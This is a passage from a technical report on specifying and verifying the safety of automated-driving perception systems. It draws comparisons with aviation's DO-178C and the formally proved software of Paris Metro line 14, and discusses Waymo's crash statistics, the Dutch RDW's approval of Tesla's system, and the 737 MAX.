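Other changes don't cause any test to fail. Suppose the old network passed parked cars at 1.2 metres and the new one passes them at 0.7 metres. If no requirement covers this distance, every test still passes, but a parked car's door that opens 0.9 metres would now hit the passing vehicle. Waymo's trouble with school buses began in a similar way, when a new release changed the predictions and exposed an old mistake in the rules. Engineers can look for such changes by running both versions on the same recordings and reviewing the largest differences in the paths, whether or not a requirement covers them. When they find a difference that matters, they can add the missing requirement.

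### Requirements debt

The engineer's remark comes from Saeeda and Abraham's *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026). They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. *Requirements debt* is their term for what accumulates when a system changes and its requirements, tests and records don't keep up. Putting off the updates makes them more work later. The table lists the main mechanisms they describe, with invented examples.

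| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | The documents no longer match what the network has learned to do | The specification covers predictions up to three seconds ahead, but the new network predicts five and the planner uses all of them |
| Validation backlog | Updates arrive faster than the team can test them | Version 8 goes out with some test results from version 6 |
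| Calibration debt | A sensor changes, but the requirements that depend on it don't | A camera with twice the resolution shows a child as 40 pixels tall at 50 metres instead of 25, and nobody revises the 40-pixel limit |
| Implicit requirements | The system gains an ability for which nobody has set a standard | The car starts to let buses pull out, but no document covers when it should |
| Assurance lag | The safety analysis falls behind the system or the standards | The hazard analysis still assumes a driver with both hands on the wheel |

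Selling in several markets adds to the work. One interviewee said that safety tests once meant only Euro NCAP, but that each country now adjusts them. A manufacturer may then have several sets of requirements for one network, and each retraining affects how the network performs against all of them.

Saeeda and Abraham argue that the debt builds up mainly because retraining moves faster than paperwork, and only partly because staff are careless. They suggest keeping a register of overdue tests and compliance gaps, recording which versions of the data, model and requirements belong together, and updating the safety case with each retraining. The register seems the most useful, because a manager who wants to release version 8 would see what nobody has retested.

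The mechanisms are plausible, and they fit the earlier interviews on labelling, in which a participant could not work out which version of a guide had caused a problem. But the evidence for some of them is weak. To support the claim that new computing hardware makes old test results obsolete, Saeeda and Abraham quote a participant who expects a move "from binaries into quantum". This is a prediction about computers, not evidence of overdue tests. They did not measure how much debt any company has or whether it made a car less safe, and they leave both to future work. The sample is also slightly less varied than they describe, since they count 13 companies but their list of participants contains 11 different company names.

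### When an update needs approval

Makers run their own checks before releasing an update. At Waymo, a program called the Critic flags poor driving in recordings from the road. The company generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in a simulator, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone. Waymo releases the new version only if it finds no unreasonable risk through its safety process.

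This routine is sensible, but the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same model. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk judging its own performance. A shared model carries some of the same risk, because if it misrepresents a situation, all three could share the error and it could go unnoticed. Human reviewers and reports from outside the company are therefore an important part of the process.

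Countries differ on whether a manufacturer needs outside approval before it updates a vehicle's software. In the United States, Tesla can send out an update without asking a regulator first (Electrek, 2026). If NHTSA later orders a recall, the remedy is often another update.

In Europe, a system's approval still affects how the maker can update it after the car is sold. UN Regulation 156 requires the maker to assess whether a software update affects any approved system and to record the result. If the update changes something the approval covers, the maker must ask the authority to extend the approval or issue a new one, which isn't necessary for a fix to the music player.

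The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved version 2026.3.6 of Tesla's system on 10 April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). RDW says in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and checked how Tesla had collected its data. The European Transport Safety Council objected in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to go beyond even the planned revision of Regulation 171. After Reuters reported allegations that Tesla had overstated its safety data, RDW replied that it had relied only partly on that data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*.

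Tesla has since had at least two updates approved. The early November update reduced the speed margin, made it reset to zero each time the car starts, and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW called the changes minor, checked them and informed the nine other countries that recognise its approval, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. RDW found no adverse effects, so the existing approval stayed in force, according to Autoblog's *RDW pakt Tesla FSD hard aan*.

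RDW approved the second on 16 November, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. The car now warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. RDW tested this version on its track and on public roads. Tesla has recently relaxed its reminders to drivers in the United States, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

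Both European updates changed identifiable features, such as a speed margin or the timing of a warning. Retraining is harder to fit into this procedure. If every retrained network counts as a change to the approved system, the authority has to examine each one. If only changes to documented characteristics count, a network that passes parked cars half a metre closer could be released without the authority knowing. The manufacturer makes the initial assessment and can only report the changes it has noticed.

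RDW's main protection against this is monitoring. It temporarily requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and can investigate or impose measures if the data raise concerns. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW calls "relevant incidents", though it did not say which incidents count as relevant.

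## Checking whether a specification is complete and met

It is hard to know what to conclude from the Dutch authority's figure of 24 million kilometres without "relevant incidents". Anyone checking a driving system has to find out whether it meets its specification and whether the specification covers what matters. These questions need different evidence, because a car can meet every requirement and still hit a pedestrian, as in the earlier rain example.

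### Testing against the requirements

In requirements-based testing, engineers write at least one test for each requirement and use the traceability links to confirm that no requirement lacks a test. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that this is routine for brakes but much harder for perception. The definition they use requires a test to have a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference (knowledge of the right answer).

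For example, a system may be required to report a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds. The limit of 0.3 seconds is the criterion, the measured delay is the metric, and a dummy appearing 25 metres ahead is the scenario. The reference is the dummy's true position, which a satellite receiver can supply on a test track. Pedestrians on public roads don't carry these receivers, so engineers have to reconstruct their positions from labelled sensor data, which may be wrong. Road tests therefore have a less reliable reference than track tests, but they include more situations that the engineers didn't anticipate.

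Even counting misses involves choosing a rule for matching detections to real objects. Hoss and colleagues mention one benchmark that accepts a match if the two centres are up to 2 metres apart, and another that requires the two boxes to overlap by at least 50%. Seen from above, a pedestrian might fill a box 60 cm square. If the detector puts the box 50 cm too far to one side, the detected and true boxes share only 9% of their combined area. The 2-metre rule counts this as a hit, while the overlap rule counts it as both a miss and a false alarm. But the 2-metre rule would also accept a detection that places a pedestrian in the car's path when they are actually on the kerb.

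In *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, Hoss (2023) reports that there seems to be no published way to fully define the rules for classifying objects as true positives, false positives or false negatives. The paper provides a checklist on which testers state their labelling policy, the sensors' field of view, how they treat hidden objects and which area matters for safety, among other things. Without these details, two laboratories could test the same detector and report different recall.

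Simulation lets engineers run thousands of cases, such as the 3,960 cut-ins described earlier, without endangering anyone. It suits planning and control better than perception, because it is hard to reproduce how real sensors interact with their surroundings. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by simulating perception errors instead of sensors. Their model takes the simulator's true list of objects, adds errors in patterns estimated from real data, and passes the altered list to the planner. Engineers can then see which errors lead to crashes. The method depends on the data used to estimate those patterns, and errors recorded on dry days are a poor guide to the errors that occur when driving through spray.

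Engineers can also replay recorded sensor data through each new version of the perception software. The data is real, but the recorded traffic can't react. If the new version would have made the car brake earlier, a lorry behind it still moves as it did in the recording.

A learned component will fail some of these tests, so somebody has to decide how much failure is acceptable. In BMW's Level 3 method, described by Werling and colleagues, engineers identify the expected deviations from the perception requirements and describe their uncertainty with "safety performance variables". The engineers accept deviations that these variables cover, then analyse the resulting risk in a statistical validation. The specification therefore allows occasional misses, but only of kinds included in the analysis.

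### What an empty record proves

Suppose dangerous events happen at a steady average rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, engineers need a record that would stay empty at most 5% of the time at that rate:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

If no events occur in n hours, the rate is thus probably below 3/n. The same rule applies to distance, so the Dutch figure of no relevant incidents in 24 million kilometres supports a rate below one per 8 million kilometres, however "relevant" is defined. The figure would be very weak evidence about deaths. At the American average of 7.8 deaths per billion kilometres, 0.19 deaths would be expected over that distance, so the most likely result for ordinary drivers would also be zero.

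The table applies the rule to targets of the kind a hazard analysis produces, assuming an average speed of 30 km/h. The last column compares each result with the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Rate to be shown | Hours needed with no event | Distance | Multiple of Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 × 10⁷ | 560 million miles | 2 |
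| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3 × 10⁸ | 5.6 billion miles | 21 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ | 56 billion miles | 206 |

Waymo added 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would need another 27 years to reach the mileage in the middle row, although its fleet is growing. A single event would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.7, making the test more than 50% longer. According to Hoss and colleagues, the original RSS paper argued that safety-critical failures should be about as rare as the strictest target requires.

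The rule also assumes that the hours were driven in the conditions the requirement covers. A million hours on dry motorways don't count towards a requirement for city streets at night, and hours in a simulator count only as far as the simulator is realistic. Engineers break a vehicle requirement down mainly because they can collect evidence about missed detections much faster than evidence about deaths. They can use that evidence only if they can justify the link between missed detections and deaths.

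### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes in the areas where it operates. It includes only surface streets, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. By this comparison, Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The first two rows below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

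| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The correction does not explain the whole difference, because without it the human rate would fall to about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. The figure for serious crashes is less exact because it is based on three events, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99%.

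An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result. It examined 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but the overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

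Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds with an insurance study, conducted with Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims even when compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This answers the objection about old cars well, but the newer cars still had ordinary drivers.

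So the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same city streets, and it doesn't depend on a definition of a pedestrian. It reflects how the sensors, the network, the driving rules and the remote assistants perform together, and it includes hazards that nobody wrote down, in proportion to how often they occur. A company with this record and a thin specification would therefore have better evidence of safety than one with an excellent specification and no miles driven.

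Waymo's data are much less informative about deaths. Showing a rate below the American average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles would take 238 million miles with no deaths, or 376 million with one. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths. There has also been at least one death that might count. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another car, whose driver fled, according to an Arizona news report, *Data*. This counts if the event is "a death in a crash involving the car" but probably not if it is "a death caused by the car", so the event has to be defined before deaths are counted.

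Waymo's crash record does not transfer easily to other places. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles, and none of the cities has much snow. The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

The next software version is harder to check, because Waymo pools the miles of many releases. Suppose a release has been on the road for six weeks at the pace of spring 2026, so that the fleet has driven about 23 million miles, or 1.2 million hours, with it. Even with no deaths, the 3/n rule would only show a rate below one death per 400,000 hours, far short of any target in the table. The older miles are still relevant if the new version is similar to the old ones, but that assumption can fail, as it did with the release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

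Those school-bus violations and the entries into closed freeway lanes also barely affected the crash record. When Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix in May 2026, federal data contained no Waymo incident there related to freeway construction, according to *Data*. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in Infobae that aggregate safety dashboards can understate unusual cases and minor incidents. Before a release, Waymo claims in its safety case that the release is safe enough, and it uses the crash record only as a check afterwards.

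### Covering the scenarios, known and unknown

Crash statistics can expose a gap in a specification only after somebody has been hurt, so engineers try to find gaps earlier. They start with scenario coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that their tests have exercised. Running all 3,960 cut-ins in the earlier grid would give 100% coverage.

They can also test far fewer cases by requiring only that every *pair* of values occurs together at least once. The longest lists in the grid have ten gaps and six speeds, so this takes at least 60 tests. These tests catch any fault that depends on one or two values. But 60 tests can miss a fault that occurs only when the gap is 10 metres, the closing speed is 50 km/h and it is raining hard, because they include at most a third of the 180 combinations of gap, closing speed and rain. Anyone who reports "100% coverage" should therefore state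 what they counted.

Either way, the percentage refers to the grid, not the road. Engineers often organise scenarios in layers, from the road layout through road works and traffic to weather and digital information. Hoss and colleagues point out that these layers don't yet include some things that affect sensors, such as how surface materials reflect radar. A test catalogue could therefore cover every layer and still omit a lorry whose sides cause radar errors.

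Hoss and colleagues identify two sources of such cases, expert knowledge and recorded driving, and each usually has to fill gaps left by the other. Experts can think of a baby on the road before one appears in any recording, while recordings contain things that no expert would suggest, although somebody has to notice them among millions of ordinary miles.

Engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how incomplete their search for types of unusual event still is. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, and engineers sort them into types. If 50 types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event belongs to a new type is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. With one unusual event per 1,000 miles, the fleet would meet a new type about every 200,000 miles. A fleet driving as many miles as Waymo's did in spring 2026 would meet about 19 new types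 a week.

The estimate doesn't show whether any of these is dangerous, and it depends on how finely the engineers sort events. It also covers only events that the fleet can recognise as unusual, so it leaves out a pedestrian whom every sensor missed. Still, a maker that claims to have found nearly all the relevant scenarios should be able to show that new types have become rare.

After release, engineers can monitor the assumptions directly. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. They work best when an assumption is exact enough to be wrong:

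| Assumption in the specification | What to measure on the road | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles ahead never brake harder than 8 m/s² | Their strongest braking | One reliable measurement of 9 m/s² |
| The car stays out of closed lanes | Entries beyond the first cone | One entry |
| Remote assistants identify school buses correctly | Answers, checked later against video | More mistakes than the safety analysis allows |
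| When the network is 80–90% sure of a pedestrian, it is right that often | How often somebody was really there | Somebody there in only 70% of cases |

None of these requires a crash, but someone has to be responsible for acting on the result. The maker also has to be able to measure it independently of the car, because a car that can't recognise cones won't record that it has entered a closed lane.

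IIHS president David Harkey said in Infobae that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion. American companies must report crashes, but a count of crashes doesn't test most of the assumptions above.

### Reading a safety case

UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Underwriters Laboratories developed with Edge Case Research, lists claims that a safety case should support with argument and evidence, but doesn't prescribe particular perception tests or pass marks. One claim is that perception provides acceptable functional performance. In the version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, the maker must support this claim with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections.

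The figures in this example of how an assessor might read that claim are invented. The maker's ODD includes night and rain. As evidence, the maker provides a test in which the network missed 160 of 20,000 pedestrians (0.8%) and raised one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres. The maker's own limit for misses is 1%, so the network appears to pass.

The assessor should look for ways the claim could be wrong even if the figures are right. For example, the misses may cluster in certain conditions. Suppose only 1,000 of the pedestrians appeared at night in rain, and the network missed 100 of them. The miss rate in those conditions is then 10%, against 0.3% everywhere else. The figures are accurate, but they don't support the claim for the whole ODD. The maker has to improve the detector, exclude rainy nights from the ODD, or show that another sensor makes up for the misses.

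The assessor would also want to know whether the 160 people were near the car's path, whether the test used the version now on sale, and who chose the 1%. The two rates in UL 4600 are therefore best treated as the minimum a maker should provide.

A claim can also be too vague to challenge. Salay and colleagues cite one from the safety case framework of Aurora, a developer of automated trucks: "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". The claim is at the framework's most detailed level, where one would expect something checkable, but it is hard to imagine a test result that would prove it false.

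The assessor should also look at what the safety case leaves out. Engineers may have given a component no safety requirements because its hazard was rated "quality management", as failing to brake was in the earlier emergency-braking example. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that weaknesses in AI perception can be dangerous even in components with this rating.

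### The Apollo audit

Makers rarely publish enough for an outsider to try any of these checks. An exception is Apollo, an open-source driving system led by the Chinese company Baidu. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) assesses the design of Apollo 7.0's perception software for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway.

The auditors described the ODD, carried out a hazard analysis and derived safety goals with risk levels. They then divided the goals among the components using a fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. This produced 58 safety requirements, in separate lists for conventional software and for machine learning. For each requirement, they identified design choices that would satisfy it, looked for these in Apollo's published material, and recorded a verdict with reasons.

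In the assessment, Apollo met 38 of the 58 requirements. It met all those for conventional software but missed most of those specific to machine learning, which accounted for all 20 failures. This fits what practitioners report in interviews about learned components, and adds evidence from a real design.

The auditors checked whether the design contained a suitable measure, not whether the measure worked on the road, so 38 out of 58 is not a safety score. They also wrote the requirements themselves, and another team might have got a different number. A company building a product on Apollo could also add what is missing. The audit is more useful for showing that outsiders can trace hazards to a design and publish each verdict for others to dispute.

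Hoss and colleagues concluded that testing perception for safety remained an open issue because the problems with criteria, scenarios and reference data had not been sufficiently solved, separately or in combination. They also found that safety standards mostly left the tests to the manufacturer. Their literature search ended in 2020, and researchers have since proposed many metrics that account for danger. However, the definition of a missed object was still being worked out in the 2023 checklist.

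### Checks for a reader

A reader who is handed a specification, and has an afternoon rather than a year, could start with these:

- Follow one requirement from the whole vehicle down to the training data. Every step should have a written reason, and the trail often ends at the model.
- Search for "sufficient", "relevant", "appropriate" and "all weather", and find out who decides what they mean.
- Check how the car detects each limit of its ODD, and whether it has time to respond.
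- For every claimed failure rate, find the number of hours and events behind it and apply the 3/n rule. Then check which software version drove those hours.
- Wherever somebody has multiplied small probabilities, look for measurements showing that the failures are independent.
- Ask for results in the worst permitted conditions as well as the average.
- Take two rules that could conflict, such as staying stopped and clearing the way, and see which one has priority.
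- Find the assumption that would do most harm if it were false, then find the measurement that would reveal this and the person who has to act on it.

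## How aviation and railways specify, and why road practice is weaker

Aviation authorities require several of the checks above, and some railway engineers go further by proving parts of their software mathematically. Carmakers face similar demands for ordinary software such as a brake controller, but road practice is weaker for the parts of a car that interpret traffic and decide how to respond.

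### A requirement behind every line of code

Developers of aircraft software normally follow the standard DO-178C to satisfy American and European authorities. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (none). *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the FAA, the American aviation authority, reconstructs the reasoning behind the standard. At Level D, developers have to show that the software's high-level requirements follow correctly from the requirements on the whole system, and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds low-level requirements in between. At Levels B and A, people who didn't write the software have to do more of the checking.

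An example, with invented figures, is a warning that sounds when a plane comes in to land with its wheels up. High-level requirements describe what the software does as seen from outside, according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. For this warning, one might be: "Below 500 feet, sound the warning within half a second if any of the three wheel legs is not locked down." Low-level requirements contain enough detail for a programmer to write the code directly, such as "Every 50 milliseconds, read the height and the three lock switches, and turn the warning on if the height is below 500 feet and at least one leg is unlocked."

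Engineers trace these links in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code, and all code must lead back to a requirement, which helps eliminate dead code, as the toolmaker Rapita Systems explains. Engineers also write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. This measurement, called structural coverage, shows whether the tests were adequate, according to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015).

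The amount of coverage depends on the level. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code go both ways. Level A adds a stricter criterion called MC/DC, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the wheel warning, five tests are enough:

| Below 500 feet | Left leg unlocked | Nose leg unlocked | Right leg unlocked | Warning |
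|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | On |
| No | Yes | No | No | Off |
| Yes | No | No | No | Off |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | On |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | On |

The first two tests differ only in height and give different results, which shows that height affects the warning. Comparing the third test with the first, fourth and fifth shows the same for each of the legs. The five tests therefore check every condition without running all 16 possible combinations. If the programmer had forgotten the nose leg, the fourth test would fail. If the programmer had added code that mutes the warning in some other situation, tests written from the requirements would probably never reach it, and the coverage measurement would show that it had not been run.

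Car standards are nearly as strict on this point. NASA's software handbook lists ISO 26262, at ASIL D, among the standards that call for MC/DC. But 100% coverage would show almost nothing about what a neural network does. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a single photograph may execute every statement in it, whether or not the network can recognise a pedestrian. An engineer also can't trace one of the network's millions of learned numbers back to a requirement.

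### Proof on Paris Metro line 14

The Paris transport operator RATP began using formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, when computers started to replace fail-safe relays. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) gives a timeline from the first computerised train protection, on the RER A line, to Meteor, the first driverless heavy metro. Meteor opened in 1998 as line 14, and its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method.

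In the B method, engineers first write an abstract model with variables, operations that change them, and an *invariant*, which is a condition that must always hold. They prove that no operation can break the invariant. Then they add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version is consistent with the previous one, until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code.

Suppose a line consists of numbered blocks of track, and loc(t) is the block that train t is in. The invariant is that two trains never share a block:

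if t ≠ u, then loc(t) ≠ loc(u).

The only operation moves a train t into a block b, and the software permits it only if b is empty. No other train was in b before the move and no other train has moved, so t is the only train in b and the invariant still holds. If the engineers forget to require an empty block, the proof fails and they can see why. The proof covers any number of trains and any sequence of moves, which no set of tests could do.

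Line 14 took about 110,000 lines of B models, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, gives figures for the proof work. Software automatically proved most of the 27,800 statements, and people had to guide the other 8.1%, or about 2,250. That took 7.1 person-months, or roughly 16 proofs per working day.

Engineers reported no bugs in testing or in service after the proof was complete. The software was still running the trains when RATP extended the line in 2024, according to CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024). CLEARSY sells the proof tool, and much of the published praise comes from people with a stake in the method. Still, about 25 years of driverless service is good evidence that the method works.

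The proofs covered only the safety-critical functions, and a proof can be valid even if its model is wrong. The model in the example above mistakenly assigns each train to only one block. A train crossing from one block to the next is in both, so its rear carriages may be in a block that the software treats as empty, and another train could hit them. A formal proof shows that the code meets the specification, but it doesn't close the semantic gap between the specification and what people intended.

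Railway engineers can find such mistakes more easily than carmakers because train lengths and track layouts are known. The same is true of interlockings, which prevent signallers from setting conflicting routes. Trains on Line 14 also don't need to recognise pedestrians, because platform doors keep passengers off the track.

### Four kinds of system compared

| | Aircraft software | Automated metro | Driver-assistance system | Automated driving system |
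|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | Aviation authority, with some checks delegated to the maker | Rail safety authority, usually with an independent assessor | An authority in Europe, the maker in the US | As for driver assistance, plus permits in some US states |
| How closed the environment is | Trained pilots and controlled traffic, but also weather and birds | Fenced track and centrally controlled trains | Open roads | Open roads within the ODD |
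| Whether requirements must be complete | Yes, for what the software does | Yes, for the safety functions | No, the driver covers the gaps | No, the maker argues that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Formal methods | Optional, with their own supplement to DO-178C | Established for interlocking and train control | Rare | Mostly research, apart from a few distance rules |
| Learned components | Guidance still in draft | No place in software proved like line 14's | Common in perception | Common in perception, increasingly in planning |

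In the aviation column, "complete" means only that the requirements cover everything the software does, not everything that could happen to the aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much that distinction matters.

### The 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

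The software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was bad. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's hazard analysis assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation. In 2019 the US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Boeing had in effect overestimated controllability, which carmakers must also estimate when they rate a hazard under ISO 26262.

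DO-178C is not designed to catch this kind of mistake. Tests written from the MCAS requirements could pass with full structural coverage even though the requirements were wrong. Holloway and Graydon note that the standard relies on correct system requirements and a separate safety process. They also found little explanation in it of why meeting its objectives should be enough. In aviation, the step from one level to the next therefore often lacks a written reason. Shahbeigi and Hawkins make the same complaint about learned components in cars.

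Regulators and Boeing dealt firmly with the mistake once it was known. Authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed the requirements so that MCAS compares readings from both sensors and activates only once per event.

### Aviation's unfinished rules for learned components

Aviation has no finished standard for learned components either. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, has been working on one since 2019, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. In August 2025, the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning to follow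 in mid-2027.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is writing rules at the same time. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them. Public comments closed in March. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not yet responded to them in September, and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June EASA (2026) also released a draft of its technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems with no human present. Comments on that draft were due by 12 August.

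EASA and Daedalean, a company that makes vision software for aircraft, extended the V-model into a W. Engineers start from requirements, manage the data, plan the learning process and train the model. They verify the trained model, implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. Then they check the data and, finally, the requirements. The second check of the model is useful because a network can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit a smaller computer. The W-model doesn't solve the problem of writing the requirements, though. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) concedes that engineers may find it difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by deriving its requirements from the system's.

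The most advanced product appears to be Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to look for other aircraft. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reports that by June 2025 it had completed two of the four audits for approval at Level C, the middle level. The company expected certification by the end of that year. In October AOPA, an American pilots' association, described it as still going through certification. PilotEye backs up existing traffic-avoidance systems by warning of hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes. Pilots can still see a glider that PilotEye misses, but a driverless taxi has no driver to see a pedestrian it misses. Aviation has therefore been cautious about a much easier use of a neural network than the one already on the roads.

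### Which explanations have evidence

*Mind the gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) traces the semantic gap to three causes: the surroundings are complex and unpredictable, so is the system, and the system takes over decisions that people used to make. All three apply to a driverless taxi. Line 14's software also replaced a driver, but engineers can write down most of what matters on a fenced track. Driver-assistance systems leave more of the decisions with a human, although Boeing's pilots show that engineers can expect too much of that human when they write a specification.

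This is a conceptual analysis, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributes. A few comparisons are more informative because one thing changes while most others stay the same.

There is fairly good evidence that open roads are one reason road specifications are weaker. The same UN body wrote a more exact rule for Level 3 driving in motorway queues than for Level 2 assistance in general. Untrained road users also make specification harder. Pilots train on the type of aircraft they fly and follow controllers' instructions, but road vehicles encounter pedestrians, including young children, who may cross at unpredictable speeds.

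The evidence is strongest for learned perception as a cause. All 20 failures in the Apollo audit concerned machine learning, although the same developer built the conventional software for the same road. Aviation authorities and companies have written requirements for decades and still struggle with learned components. The effect of learned perception is hard to separate completely from that of open roads, however. Carmakers use neural networks largely because open roads are too varied for hand-written rules, so some of the trouble with learned perception comes from the roads.

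Self-certification is a weaker explanation. If it were the main cause, specifications written for European approval should be much more complete, but the European and UN rules also leave the ODD and the acceptance criteria to the maker. Nor does requiring approval before use guarantee an independent review. The FAA approved the 737 MAX before it carried passengers, but delegated much of the review to Boeing's own staff. Self-certification probably delays the discovery of bad requirements, such as Tesla's rolling stop. Its effect on the quality of specifications is conjecture, because nobody seems to have compared specifications written under the two systems.

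Interviews with practitioners show that information gets lost between carmakers and suppliers. Aircraft makers also buy parts from suppliers, but the FAA covers supplier oversight in the same document as traceability and structural coverage. Companies can therefore divide work by contract and still have good specifications if somebody checks traceability between them.

The effect of secrecy is harder to assess, because aircraft makers don't publish their software requirements either. An aviation authority's engineers can, however, examine them during development. Secrecy may also distort the comparison with road practice, since Waymo's internal specification could be far better than the public evidence suggests.

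Some evidence suggests that faster releases weaken road practice. Practitioners told Saeeda and Abraham that updates come out faster than the documentation, and a Waymo release revealed that two rules about buses had the wrong priority. Line 14's software, by contrast, has been tested by decades of service. No study has measured whether companies that release less often write better specifications.

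Researchers may also have neglected the problem. In *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain*, Rabe, Milz and Mäder sorted 52 papers by the stage of development they addressed. Nine concerned specifying the operating domain, and only one of those included a quantitative evaluation. Of the 32 that concerned the model, 23 did. These counts are a rough indication, because the sample began with only the first 40 results from each of four databases and ends in 2020. Researchers have published much more on specification since then.

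### The Swedish workshops

In *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues recommended that the car industry learn from aerospace. They held six workshops with Swedish industry partners, reviewed 64 papers and surveyed 49 practitioners, 20 of whom worked mainly in automotive and 14 in aerospace. Only ten of the 49 thought their organisation was well prepared for machine learning in safety-critical systems.

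The recommendation came mainly from the literature review. Of the 64 papers, 29 dated from 2002 to 2007 and mostly concerned neural networks that adjust flight controls, while 25 dated from 2013 to 2016 and mostly concerned cars. Borg and colleagues inferred that carmakers could learn from work aerospace had done about a decade earlier. One lesson, from a 2006 book sponsored by NASA, is to track versions of the training data, network design and learning algorithm as carefully as versions of the code.

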